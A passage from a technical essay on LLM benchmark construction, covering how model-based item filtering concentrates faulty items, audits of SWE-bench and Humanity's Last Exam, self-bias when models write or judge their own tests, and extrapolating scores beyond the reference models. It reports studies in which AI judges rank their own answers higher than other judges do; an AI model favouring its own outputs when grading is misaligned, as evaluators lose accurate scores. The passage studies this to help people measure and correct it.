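GPT-5.6 chose each of the four answer positions about equally often, so a preference for one position can't explain its score. For each of 18 models outside the filter, Ovcharov subtracted the score that the model's position preferences alone would produce. The remaining excess was 26.5 percentage points for GPT-5.6, 24.0 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 8.1 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. None of the other 14 had more than 3.1. Ovcharov also looked for signs that the models had memorised the published questions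 and found none that explained the excess, although his control model was weaker than the models he was checking.

The filter helped somewhat. GPT-5.6 scored 78.9% on a sample of the removed items, again without seeing the question. Weighting its scores on the kept and removed items by the number of items in each group gives about 60% for the original set, so filtering lowered its score by roughly a seventh. Filtering lowered Haiku 4.5's score by almost half, from 38.3% to 20.4%, so someone who checked the filtered set only with Haiku 4.5 would have thought the problem was solved.

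Ovcharov notes that this result comes from one question bank and one filtering model. He conjectures that if stronger models keep getting better at this kind of guessing, each new round of filtering will remove the items that discriminate best between models. He also tried replacing the wrong options with correct answers to other questions. This lowered Sonnet 4.6's score without seeing the question from 38.6% to 16.8%, which is so far below chance that the options must still contain information a guesser could use to rule some of them out.

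Changing the item format may work better than filtering items. In the four-option part of LEXam, a set of Swiss law exam questions, every option refers to statements in the question, such as "i and iii", so the options mean nothing on their own. With the question hidden, GPT-5.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both scored 22.8%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, even though no items had been filtered out.

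### Why failures collect faulty items

A capable model fails an item either because the item is hard or because something is wrong with it. Suppose 3% of 1,000 items have wrong answer keys, and a model answers 90% of the other 970 correctly. It fails 97 of those, plus all 30 faulty items, assuming its answers never match a wrong key. Faulty items are then 30 of the 127 failures, or about 24%, which is eight times their share of the original pool.

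For a fault rate q and an accuracy p on sound items, the share of faulty items among the failures is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − p)).

When q is 3%, faulty items make up 6% of the items left after filtering with a model that solves half the sound items, and 61% with one that solves 98% of them. A stronger filter leaves a larger share of faulty items because it removes more sound items but hardly any faulty ones. Selecting items with middling pass rates excludes most of those with wrong answer keys, since nearly every model fails them, but it can still keep ambiguous questions that some models pass and others fail.

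Phang and colleagues similarly found that the five people who labelled each validation item in MNLI and SNLI agreed less on the items that survived stronger filters. Some of these items may have been mislabelled and others may be open to two readings, and accuracy against a single label is a bad measure for either kind.

Humanity's Last Exam had reviewers check questions after the filter, but they didn't have to fully verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After audits and corrections, Phan and colleagues estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, and with about 18% of those in biology, chemistry and health. The 18% figure rises to 25% if a single dissenting reviewer counts as disagreement.

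Zhai and colleagues reviewed all 2,500 questions, accepting 668 unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Many of the revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores. On text-only questions where the question or answer had changed, models gained 30 to 40 percentage points, with GPT-5.2 rising from 14% to 52%. GPT-5.2 gained 10 points over the whole text-only set, which suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected scoring. The gains may be somewhat too large because models helped to check and repair the questions, which could have pulled the new answers towards what models tend to say.

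Faulty items also accumulate among those that models fail when no model was used to select the items. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from public software projects, each with automated tests that a model's solution must pass. Three engineers checked every problem before the set was released in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which OpenAI's o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138.

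In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the problem description. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description. A further 5.1% had other flaws.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 problems audited. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in the suite, and the audit did not cover the other 362. An audit of failures also can't find tests that are too lenient, because a problem with such a test looks solved. The audit left only 56 of the 138 problems as possible evidence of a real limit in o3's ability. As models improve, the unsolved part of any suite comes to resemble a set of problems selected because models fail them.

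### How to filter more safely

A team that still needs a hard suite should filter with several models from different families. Ovcharov recommends this and accepts that fewer items will remain. Phang and colleagues expect this approach to reduce the extra penalty for any one model, but not the surplus of items on which people disagree.

Selecting only the items that every reference model fails gives a harder suite than selecting those that at least one fails, but a larger share of its items are faulty. Suppose three models each solve 90% of the sound items and make independent errors. Selecting the items that all three fail leaves about one sound item alongside the 30 faulty ones. If one failure is enough, 263 sound items remain and the faulty share is 10%. Real models' errors overlap, which would move the faulty share under both rules towards the 24% for a single model.

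In *Keeping Up with the Language Models*, Baldini, Yadav and colleagues (2023) used the lenient rule for a test of social bias, keeping an item if at least one of three models got it wrong. They left a fourth model, ALBERT, out of the filter to see whether the items would be hard for it too. ALBERT scored 68.9%, down from above 90% on the original test, so the difficulty carried over, at least to a model of the same generation. The team could copy this design by filtering with one model from each of three families and using the fourth family as the check.

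Repeated runs reduce the role of luck. An item that a model solves nine times in ten has a 10% chance of being kept after a single run. If the team runs the model eight times and keeps only items with at most four correct answers, the chance falls to 0.5%. These figures assume that the runs are independent. At a temperature of zero a model will usually repeat its answer to an identical prompt, so Ovcharov varied the order of the options.

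People then have to check every remaining item. Baldini and colleagues rejected 1,463 of their 5,239 machine-generated sentences (28%) because the sentences were incoherent or didn't express a stereotype. One author did the checking in about 16 hours. Checking expert questions takes far longer, and the flaws that three engineers missed in SWE-bench Verified suggest a quick review isn't enough. For the team's 127 failures, two experts could each solve every item without seeing the answer key, and a third could settle any disagreement.

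Reviewers can use automated flagging to decide which items to check first. OpenAI had recommended another suite, SWE-bench Pro, as a replacement. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited that suite too, first using a system that searched models' attempts and failure records for signs of faulty tasks.

Finally, the team should keep an unfiltered random sample and report every model's score on it beside the score on the selected items. The 200 items set aside at the start can serve as this sample. The team should also check all of their answer keys, including those for items that models seem to solve. For a model that gets 90% of the 200 items right, the standard error is about 2 percentage points. If a model ranks near the top on the random sample but near the bottom on the selected items, and it shares a base model with one of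 the filtering models, the selection is the likely cause of the difference.

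## Whether the system under test can be left out of its own validation set

The team's new model can't have filtered the 1,000 items, because nobody on the team has run it yet. But two of the 12 reference models are earlier releases from the same developer, and the team may also want a model to draft questions or mark written answers. Filtering, drafting and marking can each give a system, or a close relative of it, some influence over the test later used to evaluate that system.

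### How a system enters its own evaluation

| Role | What the system contributes | Likely effect on its own score |
|---|---|---|
| Author | Questions, answer keys or both | Higher, mainly because its mistakes become the key |
| Filtering model | Answers that decide which items stay | Lower if the team keeps its failures, higher if the team keeps its successes |
| Member of the calibration panel | One row of the table used to estimate difficulty | Small, in either direction |
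| Judge | Marks for written answers | Usually higher |
| Source of transcripts | Sample outputs on which the team tunes prompts and scoring | Usually higher |
| Relative | Any of the above, through a model with the same base or one trained on the other's outputs | Usually the same direction, but weaker |

Tuning on transcripts is easy to overlook. Suppose a team writes a program to extract answers from model A's transcripts, and A always puts its chosen letter on the last line. Model B sometimes puts the letter in the middle of a sentence, and the program misses 5% of B's answers. If B's true score is 70%, its measured score will be about 66.5%.

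A similar thing happens if people check the answer keys only on items A failed. They will correct the wrong keys that lowered A's score and leave the ones that happen to match A's mistakes.

Relatives range from models by the same developer to modified copies of the system itself, which some teams use to check tests of behaviour.

### Filtering with one of two equal models

Suppose models A and B are equally good. Each reliably answers 600 of 1,000 four-option items correctly and picks at random on the other 400, getting about 100 of those right, so both score about 70%. The team keeps only the 300 or so items that A gets wrong.

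A's score on these items depends entirely on how it guesses. It scores 0% if it repeats its earlier answers and 25% if it guesses afresh.

B's score depends on how much its knowledge overlaps with A's. If the two are independent, B knows 180 of the 300 items and correctly guesses 30 of the other 120, which gives it 210 correct answers, or 70%. If B instead knows 480 of the items that A knows and only 120 of the 400 that A doesn't, it knows about 90 of the 300 and correctly guesses about 52 more, for a score of 47.5%.

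| Model | All 1,000 items | The 300 items A fails |
|---|---|---|
| A, repeating its answers | 70% | 0% |
| A, guessing afresh | 70% | 25% |
| B, with knowledge independent of A's | 70% | 70% |
| B, knowing 120 of the 400 items A doesn't | 70% | 47.5% |

No adjustment can recover A's ability from its filtered score. B's score is also hard to interpret unless we know how closely B resembles A. For example, Phang and colleagues found that filtering penalized models with the same base as the filtering model. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) also warns that such a filter can remove coverage of skills that a task requires but the filtering model has already mastered.

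If the team instead keeps the 700 items A gets right, the bias reverses. A scores 100% if it repeats its answers and 89% if it guesses again. B scores 70% if its knowledge is independent of A's and about 80% if it overlaps with A's as above.

Calibration is much less sensitive to one model. If 5 of 11 models solve an item, its pass rate is 45%. Adding A to the panel changes that to 50% if A solves the item and 42% if it doesn't. The largest possible change is one twelfth, or 8.3 percentage points, which happens when A is the only model to solve an item or the only one to fail it. Adding A makes some items look easier and others harder, so the changes partly cancel out over the suite.

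Models related to A can make the effect larger. In a panel of 12, three models that always gave the same answer could move an item's pass rate by up to 25 percentage points. Calibration also becomes filtering if the team uses the pass rate as a cut-off. If the team drops every item that no model solves, A's success alone is enough to keep an item in the suite.

### Models tested on items they wrote

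*SILENCER* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) provides the best measurement of how much a model gains from taking a test it wrote. Seven models each wrote benchmarks in mathematics and language understanding, and all seven took them. The researchers divided each model's accuracy by the average accuracy of a set of reference models, then compared this ratio on the model's own benchmark with the ratio on an established benchmark labelled by people. On average, the ratio was higher on the model's own benchmark by 0.103 in mathematics and 0.058 in language understanding. In mathematics, a model that was exactly average on the human-labelled benchmark would look about 10% better than average on its own, a gain of about six percentage points if the average accuracy were 60%.

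Most of this bias came from the answer keys. The bias in mathematics was 0.092 when a model supplied only the answer key for questions written by people, and 0.021 when the model only reworded the questions. It was 0.025 when the model supplied the questions and OpenAI's o3-mini, standing in for human annotators, reworded and answered them. These parts add up to more than the total, so they probably overlap.

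The answer key has a large effect because A can get credit for repeating its own mistakes. o3-mini judged about 12% of the generated mathematics keys to be wrong. If A writes 120 wrong keys in a set of 1,000 and later repeats all 120 mistakes, it gains 12 percentage points of false credit, while a model that answers those items correctly loses 12 points. The most useful precaution is therefore to have somebody else determine the correct answers, even if A drafts the questions.

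On tasks without a single correct answer, the model that writes the test often scores the answers too. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested this with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. Each model wrote 200 texts in each of four languages that are scarce in training data, including Bemba and Aymara. All three models translated the texts into English, and the model that wrote each text then scored its translations. On average, every model ranked its own translations first.

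The researchers measured self-bias as the gap between the rank a model gave itself, out of three places, and the average rank the other two models gave it. When each model both wrote the texts and judged the translations, the gap was 0.26 places for Gemini, 0.29 for GPT-4.1 and 0.55 for Claude. When the models only wrote the texts and an unrelated automatic metric scored the translations, the gaps fell to 0.12, 0.24 and 0.09. When the models only judged translations of texts that people had written, the gaps were between 0.30 and 0.44. Xu and colleagues conclude that the biases from writing and judging compound. But the two don't simply add together, because GPT-4.1's gap was larger when it only judged than when it did both jobs.

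Self-bias nearly disappeared when the models wrote in English and translated into Bemba or Aymara, with gaps of at most 0.15 places in either direction. The researchers explain this by saying that each model writes more narrowly and distinctively in a language it knows poorly. The three models also mostly agreed on how to rank three much weaker open models, although GPT-4.1 favoured one of them. A strong model may therefore be acceptable as the author of a test for much weaker, unrelated systems, but not of a test that compares it with its closest rivals.

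### Models that judge their own answers

A judge may prefer its own answers because they are better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) controls for this by comparing different judges' rankings of the same answer. Eight models from four families answered 620 questions that US physicians had asked while treating patients. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question without being told which model wrote each one.

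On average, a model placed its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did. The gap ranged from 0.32 places for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 had a gap of only 0.97, but the other judges already placed it second on average, so it could hardly have placed itself much higher. Removing the marking criteria left the average gap at 1.26, and showing the models' names reduced it by only 0.09. In simulated consultations with patients, the gap was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

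These gaps measure disagreement with other models rather than error. A model presumably writes answers that it would also grade highly, so some disagreement is expected. Only expert marks could show which judges were right, and the physicians had not finished reviewing the answers.

The bias also extends to other models in the judge's family. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) tested four families of open models and never let a model judge its own answers. Judges compared answers in pairs, in both orders, making 9,312 judgements. Comparing how different judges treated the same family's answers gave a same-family advantage of 3.4 to 8.4 points across the four families, with 7.6 points for both Qwen and Yi. The more obvious method, comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others, mixes bias with answer quality. It made Qwen's judge look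 heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi's look fair, because Qwen's answers were the strongest of the four and Yi's the weakest.

Controlling for quality with human ratings barely changed the result. Awuni and colleagues found that judges assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from their own family, which suggests that familiarity explains part of the preference. However, the judges were fairly old and unreliable. Swapping the order of the two answers changed the verdict in 55% of comparisons.

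Strict marking criteria do not fully prevent models from favouring their own answers. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) asked 12 models to check requirements that a program could also check, such as whether an answer contained commas or whether code would pass a test. On the coding tasks, GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to mark a failed test as passed for its own code as for an unrelated model's code. However, 97% of GPT-5's verdicts were correct, so the ratio makes the problem look worse than it was. On the non-coding tasks, the bias was statistically significant for only two of the 12 judges. With the more subjective criteria of HealthBench, a test of medical chat, self-preference changed models' scores by up to 10 points, and some judges were harsher on themselves.

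Some studies may overstate self-preference. A model that can't solve a problem may also fail to notice that an answer is wrong, whoever wrote it. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how a judge treats its own wrong answers with how it treats wrong answers from an equally capable model, and counts only the difference as bias. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, found no self-preference when models blindly judged selections made by models on a task with no correct answer. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score even when the label was false. The lack of self-preference in blind judging here fits the idea that much of the preference in other blind tests comes from writing style.

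The team can avoid the problem most simply by using items that a program can mark. If an item needs a judge, the judge should come from a model family with no model in the comparison.

### Five filtering families and three outside models

*JMedEthicBench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of whether models refuse unethical medical requests in Japanese, shows how hard it is to rule out bias after building a suite. *JMedEthicBench* put each draft question to one model from each of five families and kept the question if at least two models refused to answer. Because refusals earn high scores, this filter selects questions on which some of these models already did well, which might raise the scores of all five families.

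To check for this, the researchers compared 15 models from those families with three that were not used to build the suite (Grok-4, GLM-4.5 and Kimi-K2). Scores run from 1 to 10.

| Group | Models | Mean safety score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 3 | 8.81 |
| GPT | 4 | 8.75 |
| Qwen | 4 | 6.27 |
| Gemini | 2 | 5.66 |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 5.62 |
| Outside models | 3 | 6.17 |

Only Claude and GPT scored far above the outside models, and a test across all 18 found no significant difference (p = 0.30). Liu and colleagues conclude that the high scores probably reflect real differences in safety.

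They may be right, but three outside models provide little evidence. The average for the 15 is about 1.1 points higher, with a bootstrap interval for the difference of 0.03 to 2.11, so the results are consistent with a bias of a full point. The standard deviation between models is at least 1.4 points, judging by the family averages alone. With 15 models in one group and three in the other, a standard test would have a good chance of detecting a true difference only if it were about 2.5 points or more. The researchers acknowledge that the comparison has little power and that the models used for filtering share training lineage with the models tested.

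The comparison also shares a flaw with the obvious method for measuring family bias in judges: it compares different models, so a real difference in safety can mask an effect of the filter or be mistaken for one. DeepSeek's low average doesn't rule out a benefit from the filter, because it might have scored even lower without the filter. A better check would keep the model the same and change the filter. For example, the builders could ignore Claude's refusals, keep the questions that at least two of the other four families refused, and see whether Claude's score falls.

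In contrast to the work on self-written tests, Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written than on others, after adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen showed no clear difference. Evaluators therefore can't safely assume the direction of the bias for a new kind of test.

### When exclusion fails or costs too much

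Little is lost by leaving a system out if other models can serve the same purpose. The loss is greater if the system is the only one that can solve the hardest items, because the team may then have no evidence that those items are solvable. But if the team includes the system's answers, it may end up treating them as the answer key. Removing the strongest reference models also removes information about item difficulty.

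A reasonable compromise is to treat the system's answers as suggestions to check. If the system proposes a solution to an item that every other model failed, an expert, a proof checker or program tests can determine whether the solution is right. The team should also check the items that the system fails, or it will confirm only items that favour the system.

Exclusion can also fail unnoticed, because developers don't always disclose what they trained a model on. The two models that Kim and colleagues found to make nearly identical errors came from different companies with no known link. A team can look for undisclosed relationships by running the new system on spare items that won't be in the suite and correlating its errors with those of the reference models. But a high correlation doesn't prove a shared origin, and Pombal and colleagues say it is an open question how to define and measure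 relatedness.

*Preference Leakage* (2025) measured judges' bias when they marked models trained on another model's outputs. The bias was 23.6% when the judge itself had produced the training data, 19.3% when the data came from a model derived from the judge and used the same instructions, 8.9% when the judge and data source belonged to the same series, and 2.8% when they shared only a family. A reference model from another company that was trained on the system's outputs may therefore be more closely related to the system than an old release from the system's own developer. If many developers train on outputs from the same few models, the team may not find any fully independent reference models.

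Finally, if each system is left out when its own test is built, different systems take different tests. That doesn't matter with one new model, but a comparison of 12 could produce 12 versions of the suite, and a score of 60% on one might be as good as 65% on another.

### Ways to leave models out

In leave-one-model-out construction, the team rebuilds the suite for each model using only the others. In leave-one-family-out construction, it also removes the model's relatives. Adding a third model, C, to the earlier example shows why this matters. C also knows 600 items, but its knowledge is independent of A's and B's. A's and B's knowledge overlaps as described above, so A scores 47.5% on the items B fails.

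Suppose the suite for each model consists of the items that every filtering model fails. If the team leaves only A out of A's filter, A's suite consists of the roughly 90 items that B and C both fail, and A scores 47.5% because it is similar to B. C's suite consists of the roughly 158 items that A and B both fail, and C scores 70%. A and C are equally good, but C looks far better. If the team also leaves B out of A's filter, A's suite consists of the 300 items that C fails, and A also scores 70%.

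Repeating the selection takes little computation because the team already has every reference model's answers. With 12 models in four families, it would need four versions of the suite, one per family, instead of 12. Most of the work is having people check every item that appears in any version. If authors wrote the items against a particular model, repeating the selection won't remove that model's influence, and the team needs new items written against another model.

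A simpler option is to use separate models for selecting items and for reporting results. *JMedEthicBench* did this with its two scoring models, which don't appear in the main results. However, one of the scorers was GPT-4o-mini, and the tested models included the related GPT-5. With this option, the team can't report scores for the models it used to select items. It could select with older models that nobody needs to compare, but those are worse at filtering items.

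Rotating the filter among model families lets every model appear in the results. The team could build three blocks of 100 items, each filtered by a different family, and add 100 unfiltered items that all models answer. Each model skips the block its own family filtered. The blocks will differ in difficulty, so the team fits the Rasch model to all the answers together, treating skipped items as missing rather than wrong. The 100 common items link the blocks, as the shared items linked the January and October calibrations. A model that skips one block answers 300 items instead of 400, which raises the standard error of its score by about 15%.

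Yuan and colleagues tested a weaker version of this idea for item writing by mixing items from several models without excluding any. With three models writing items, self-bias in mathematics was 0.031, about what one would expect if a third of the items kept their original bias. With seven, it was 0.008. Their full method also had the models reword each other's questions and correct each other's answer keys, and it gave less weight to the more biased models. This brought the bias close to zero on all three tasks they tried, but used about 30% more tokens. Mixing works less well for filtering if items are kept only when every model fails them, because each filtering model then still scores near zero.

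The team can also report results with and without the affected items or marks. Ansari and colleagues' averages allow this comparison for their medical questions. With all eight judges, GPT-5.6 Sol comes fourth with an average rank of 4.30, just ahead of Claude Sonnet 5 at 4.39. Without the marks each model gave itself, Sol's average becomes 4.67 and Sonnet 5's becomes 4.47, so they swap places. The other six models keep their positions. The comparison takes almost no extra work if the builders have stored the individual marks, but it can't undo filtering unless they have also kept the rejected items.

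### Whether to require exclusion

The argument for requiring exclusion is strongest where the system's influence can determine its score. Disclosing that A filtered the suite doesn't repair the result, because readers still can't tell how good A is. Many readers will also see only a ranking, not the note explaining who filtered the items. And a developer that tests its own model has an incentive to choose the arrangement that suits it, even if it discloses every step.

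The case for disclosure is that nobody can verify full exclusion. A strict rule would favour developers that reveal little about their training, because evaluators can only exclude the related models they know about. It would also discard useful answers from the strongest models to prevent a change in pass rates that is often only a few points. If the builders publish the full response table, including rejected items, others can repeat the selection without any model they distrust.

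A single rule makes little sense because the roles differ. A system and its known relatives should not filter the items, supply unchecked answer keys or act as the only judge. If they are used for calibration, the team probably only needs to disclose their use, as long as it doesn't drop items based on pass rates and repeats the analysis without them.

The team can exclude the new model without losing any data, since its answers don't exist yet. Removing its developer's two earlier releases from the filter is also easy, because ten other models remain. Leaving them out of calibration would raise the best-case standard error of an item's difficulty from 0.58 to 0.63, assuming the models are independent. The increase would be larger if those two were the strongest models. The team can estimate difficulties with and without the two releases and publish both resulting scores for the new model.

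## Scoring a model that lies outside the reference class

Suppose the new model solves 196 of 200 items, while the best of the 12 reference models solved 170. The items' difficulty ratings are based on weaker models' results, so the team has to extrapolate to estimate the new model's ability.

### How to tell that a model is outside the class

A score near the ceiling is the most obvious sign that a model lies outside the reference class. Under the Rasch model, a model of ability 4 solves 98.2% of items of difficulty 0, and a model of ability 5 solves 99.3%. On 200 such items, their expected scores are 196.4 and 198.7, and the gap between their scores has a standard deviation of about 2.2 items. Two wrong answer keys could hide a one-unit difference in ability. If the items had a difficulty of 4.5, the expected scores would be 75.5 and 124.5, a gap of five standard deviations. An item that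 every model passes therefore gives almost no information about which model is strongest. For measuring a model of ability 4, one item of difficulty 4 gives as much information as about 14 items of difficulty 0.

The second sign is that the model's estimated ability exceeds the highest in the reference class by more than the estimate's standard error. If a model solves every item, the maximum-likelihood estimate of its ability is infinite. Software that reports a finite estimate in this case relies on a prior assumption about how abilities are distributed.

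A model can also have an ordinary ability but an unusual pattern of answers. For example, a model of ability 1 should solve about 95% of items of difficulty −2, so it should fail about two out of 40, and 12 failures would be a poor fit. The usual check squares the difference between each answer's score and its predicted probability P, divides the square by P(1 − P) and averages the results. The average is close to 1 when the answers fit the predictions and about 6 in this example. The team should calculate the same number for each reference model, since some of them may fit badly too. The team should also read the 12 failed items, because refusals or badly formatted answers can produce the same pattern as a real weakness.

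### Predicting strong models from weak ones

*Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) measures how much a weak reference class can worsen score predictions from short benchmarks. To build a short benchmark, a team uses the answers of some source models to pick a small share of the items. The team then runs a new model on only those items and predicts the model's score on the full benchmark. The paper's own method picks items that are informative about the total score but not redundant with one another, then predicts the full score with a regression that takes pairs of items into account.

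In the main experiments, the source models covered the same range of scores as the models whose scores were predicted. For a harder test, the researchers drew 30 source models from the bottom 70% or bottom half of all models and predicted scores only for the top 30%. The table gives the typical error (root mean squared error) in percentage points, averaged over seven benchmarks, when the short version of each benchmark contained 10% of its items.

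| Method | Sources like the targets | Sources from bottom 70% | Sources from bottom half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowyer and colleagues' method | 1.9 | 8.6 | 11.4 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, with the same regression | 2.3 | 8.5 | 11.2 |
| Anchor Points | 4.9 | 10.1 | 11.7 |
| Method based on item response theory | 2.4 | 4.1 | 4.3 |
| Average of a random sample | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 |
| Augmented inverse propensity weighting | 3.0 | 3.5 | 3.6 |

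The most accurate method in the first column is among the worst in the other two. It also puts about 24% of model pairs in the wrong order there, compared with 8% when the sources resemble the targets. A random sample gets about 12% of pairs wrong in either case.

The regressions learn how answers on a few items relate to total scores among weak models, and that relationship doesn't hold for strong ones. Even in the main experiments, Bowyer and colleagues found that their method underestimated scores near the top of the range, and they advise against using it on models much stronger or weaker than the source models. Averaging a model's scores on a random sample of items doesn't depend on such a relationship.

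Error rose much less when a model came from a new developer than when its ability was unlike that of the source models. When the researchers held out a whole model family, such as Qwen or Llama, their method's error stayed at 1.9 points. Li and colleagues got a similar result with later models and with the Mixtral family. However, both studies used the Open LLM Leaderboard, so the source models may still have included models related to a held-out family.

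### How augmented inverse propensity weighting works

Only one structured method did better than the plain random sample. Bowyer and colleagues credit it to *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (2025), which proposed it for predicting models more powerful than the sources. It has four steps:

1. Draw a random sample of n items from the full set of N, run the new model on them and take its average score.
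2. On those n items, fit a regression that predicts the new model's answer to an item from the source models' answers to the same item.
3. Use the regression to predict the new model's answers on all N items, which is possible because the source models have answered all of them.
4. Subtract the average prediction on the sample from the average prediction on the other items, multiply the difference by (N − n)/N, and add the result to the sample score.

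For example, the new model might solve 80% of a random sample of 100 items out of 1,000. If the regression predicts 80% on the sample and 76% on the other 900 items, the sample was probably a little easier than the rest. The corrected estimate for all 1,000 items is 80 + 0.9 × (76 − 80), or 76.4%. A regression that was 10 points too pessimistic about every item would predict 70% and 66%, and the estimate would still be 76.4%.

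The method tolerates weak source models because the level of the score comes from the new model's own answers. The source models only help correct for a lucky or unlucky sample. If their answers are unrelated to the new model's, the correction should be close to zero, and the score will be close to the ordinary sample average.

The advantage is small, though. The two methods' confidence intervals overlap on every measure that Bowyer and colleagues report, so a team that doesn't want to fit a regression loses little by reporting the average score on the 200 items it set aside at random. At a true score of 80%, the standard error of that average would be about 2.8 points.

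### Learning from how a model solves easy items

Both methods estimate a score on the existing items. If several models score close to 100% on them, an accurate estimate won't show which is strongest. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* looks for that information in transcripts, the full records of how models solved each item.

The researchers grouped models by the half-year in which they were released and used each group as the reference class for the next. They called an item saturated if the three strongest reference models all solved it. The prediction methods used only correct solutions to saturated items to predict abilities measured on the harder items.

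Pairwise judging worked best. One of the reference models, acting as the judge, is given two correct solutions to the same item, in both orders, and predicts which came from the more capable model. Comparisons between reference models establish how the judge's choices relate to differences in ability, and comparisons with the new model then place it on the same ability scale.

The mean squared error was 0.26 over 16 models from late 2025 and early 2026, in science, mathematics, coding and cybersecurity. A baseline that assigned every new model the average ability of the previous half-year's models had a mean squared error of 1.37. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 0.5 and 1.2 units of ability.

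That baseline is easy to beat because it assumes no progress. In the study's listed abilities, the coding average rose by 1.2 units between the first and second halves of 2025 and by 1.0 in the next half-year. A forecast that repeated the earlier gain would have had a squared error of about 0.14 for the early 2026 models, compared with 0.11 for judging. This comparison is rough because the listed abilities also cover the easy items. But a trend gives every new model the same score, so it can't help a team decide whether a particular release is unusually strong.

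The advantage also shrank when the researchers defined saturation more strictly, counting an item as saturated only if every reference model and every new model solved it. The error was then about half the baseline's, rather than a fifth. Some of the original result may therefore have come from items that were not quite saturated.

The clearest failure came in early 2025 with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Judging underrated the mathematical ability of the five reasoning models tested by 2.1 to 3.0 units. With an error of that size, the Rasch model predicts that an AI model will solve an item 5% to 11% of the time when it actually solves it half the time. Hiding the reasoning from the judge cut the squared error from 6.20 to 3.37, still far above the 0.24 for three ordinary models from the same period.

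In the main test, by contrast, the errors from judging did not grow as new models moved further above the strongest reference model. A new kind of model may be a bigger problem for this method than a stronger model of a familiar kind. The references also need to be recent as well as strong. For science models from early 2026, the squared error was 0.25 with references from the preceding half-year, 0.47 with references six months older, and 10.39 with references from 2023.

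### Writing harder items for an old scale

Another approach is to write items hard enough for the new model and place their difficulties on the existing scale. Wang, Yu and Zhang (2026) call their version dynamic boundary evaluation in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks*. It tests whether a model refuses harmful requests, doesn't refuse harmless ones, follows instructions with constraints, and resists pressure to agree with a user's false claims.

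The researchers first calibrated a bank of items on nine reference models, running each model 40 times on each item. A new model takes an adaptive test from this bank. If its ability falls outside the range of the nine reference models, a search program combines simple requests with features that make them harder, such as a length limit or a role-play frame. The program collects around 50 combinations that the new model passes about half the time.

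The nine old models then attempt these new items, again 40 times each. Their abilities stay fixed, so their pass rates determine the new items' difficulties. The researchers then re-estimate the new model's ability from the old and new items together.

This only works if the old models can sometimes pass the new items. In the refusal test, the nine old models had abilities from −0.76 to 1.05, while a new model, Falcon-H1R-7B, had an estimated ability of about 3.3. On an item with a difficulty of 3.3, the strongest old model should succeed in about four of 40 attempts and the weakest in fewer than one. The estimate of the item's difficulty therefore depends mostly on a few successes by the best old models. At a difficulty of 6, even the strongest would usually fail all 40 attempts, and the team would have only a lower bound on the difficulty.

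The method also assumes that one scale fits both the old and the new items. If it does, a model's estimated ability should depend little on which old items are used alongside the new ones. Wang and colleagues' results allow a partial check because they include one estimate using all the old items and another using only those from the adaptive test.

| Behaviour and new model | Range of the nine old models | All old items, no new ones | All old items plus new ones | Adaptive test's items plus new ones |
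|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal, Falcon-H1R-7B | −0.76 to 1.05 | 3.60 | 3.28 | 3.12 |
| Refusal, phi-4 | −0.76 to 1.05 | 2.19 | 2.26 | 2.80 |
| Refusal, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −0.76 to 1.05 | 1.78 | 1.79 | 2.01 |
| Not over-refusing, Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.27 to 0.81 | −2.20 | −2.22 | −2.34 |
| Following constraints, Falcon-H1R-7B | −1.25 to 0.96 | 1.38 | 1.76 | 1.99 |
| Resisting pressure, Phi-4-reasoning-plus | −2.44 to 2.18 | 3.13 | 2.96 | 2.35 |

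The last two columns differ by 0.12 to 0.61 units, although all their standard errors are below 0.05. Those standard errors leave out uncertainty in the item difficulties, which explains some of the disagreement. The rest suggests that the scale isn't very precise outside the old range. All the estimates place the models on the same side of that range, so the method seems good enough to show that a model is outside it, but not to separate two models half a unit apart.

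Some evidence supports the method. Wang and colleagues removed each of the nine models in turn, recalibrated the items on the other eight and estimated the removed model's ability. The estimate never changed by more than 0.082 units, even for the strongest model, which is outside the range of the other eight. However, they had used all nine models to choose the items, and the strongest may not be much stronger than the next.

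The team could run a stricter test on its own 12 models by setting aside the strongest three, calibrating the old items on the other nine, and writing new items at the limit of one of the three. If the nine models' results on the new items give roughly the same ability estimate for that model as a calibration on the full class, the extension has worked at least once over a known distance.

### Validating on later models and unseen developers

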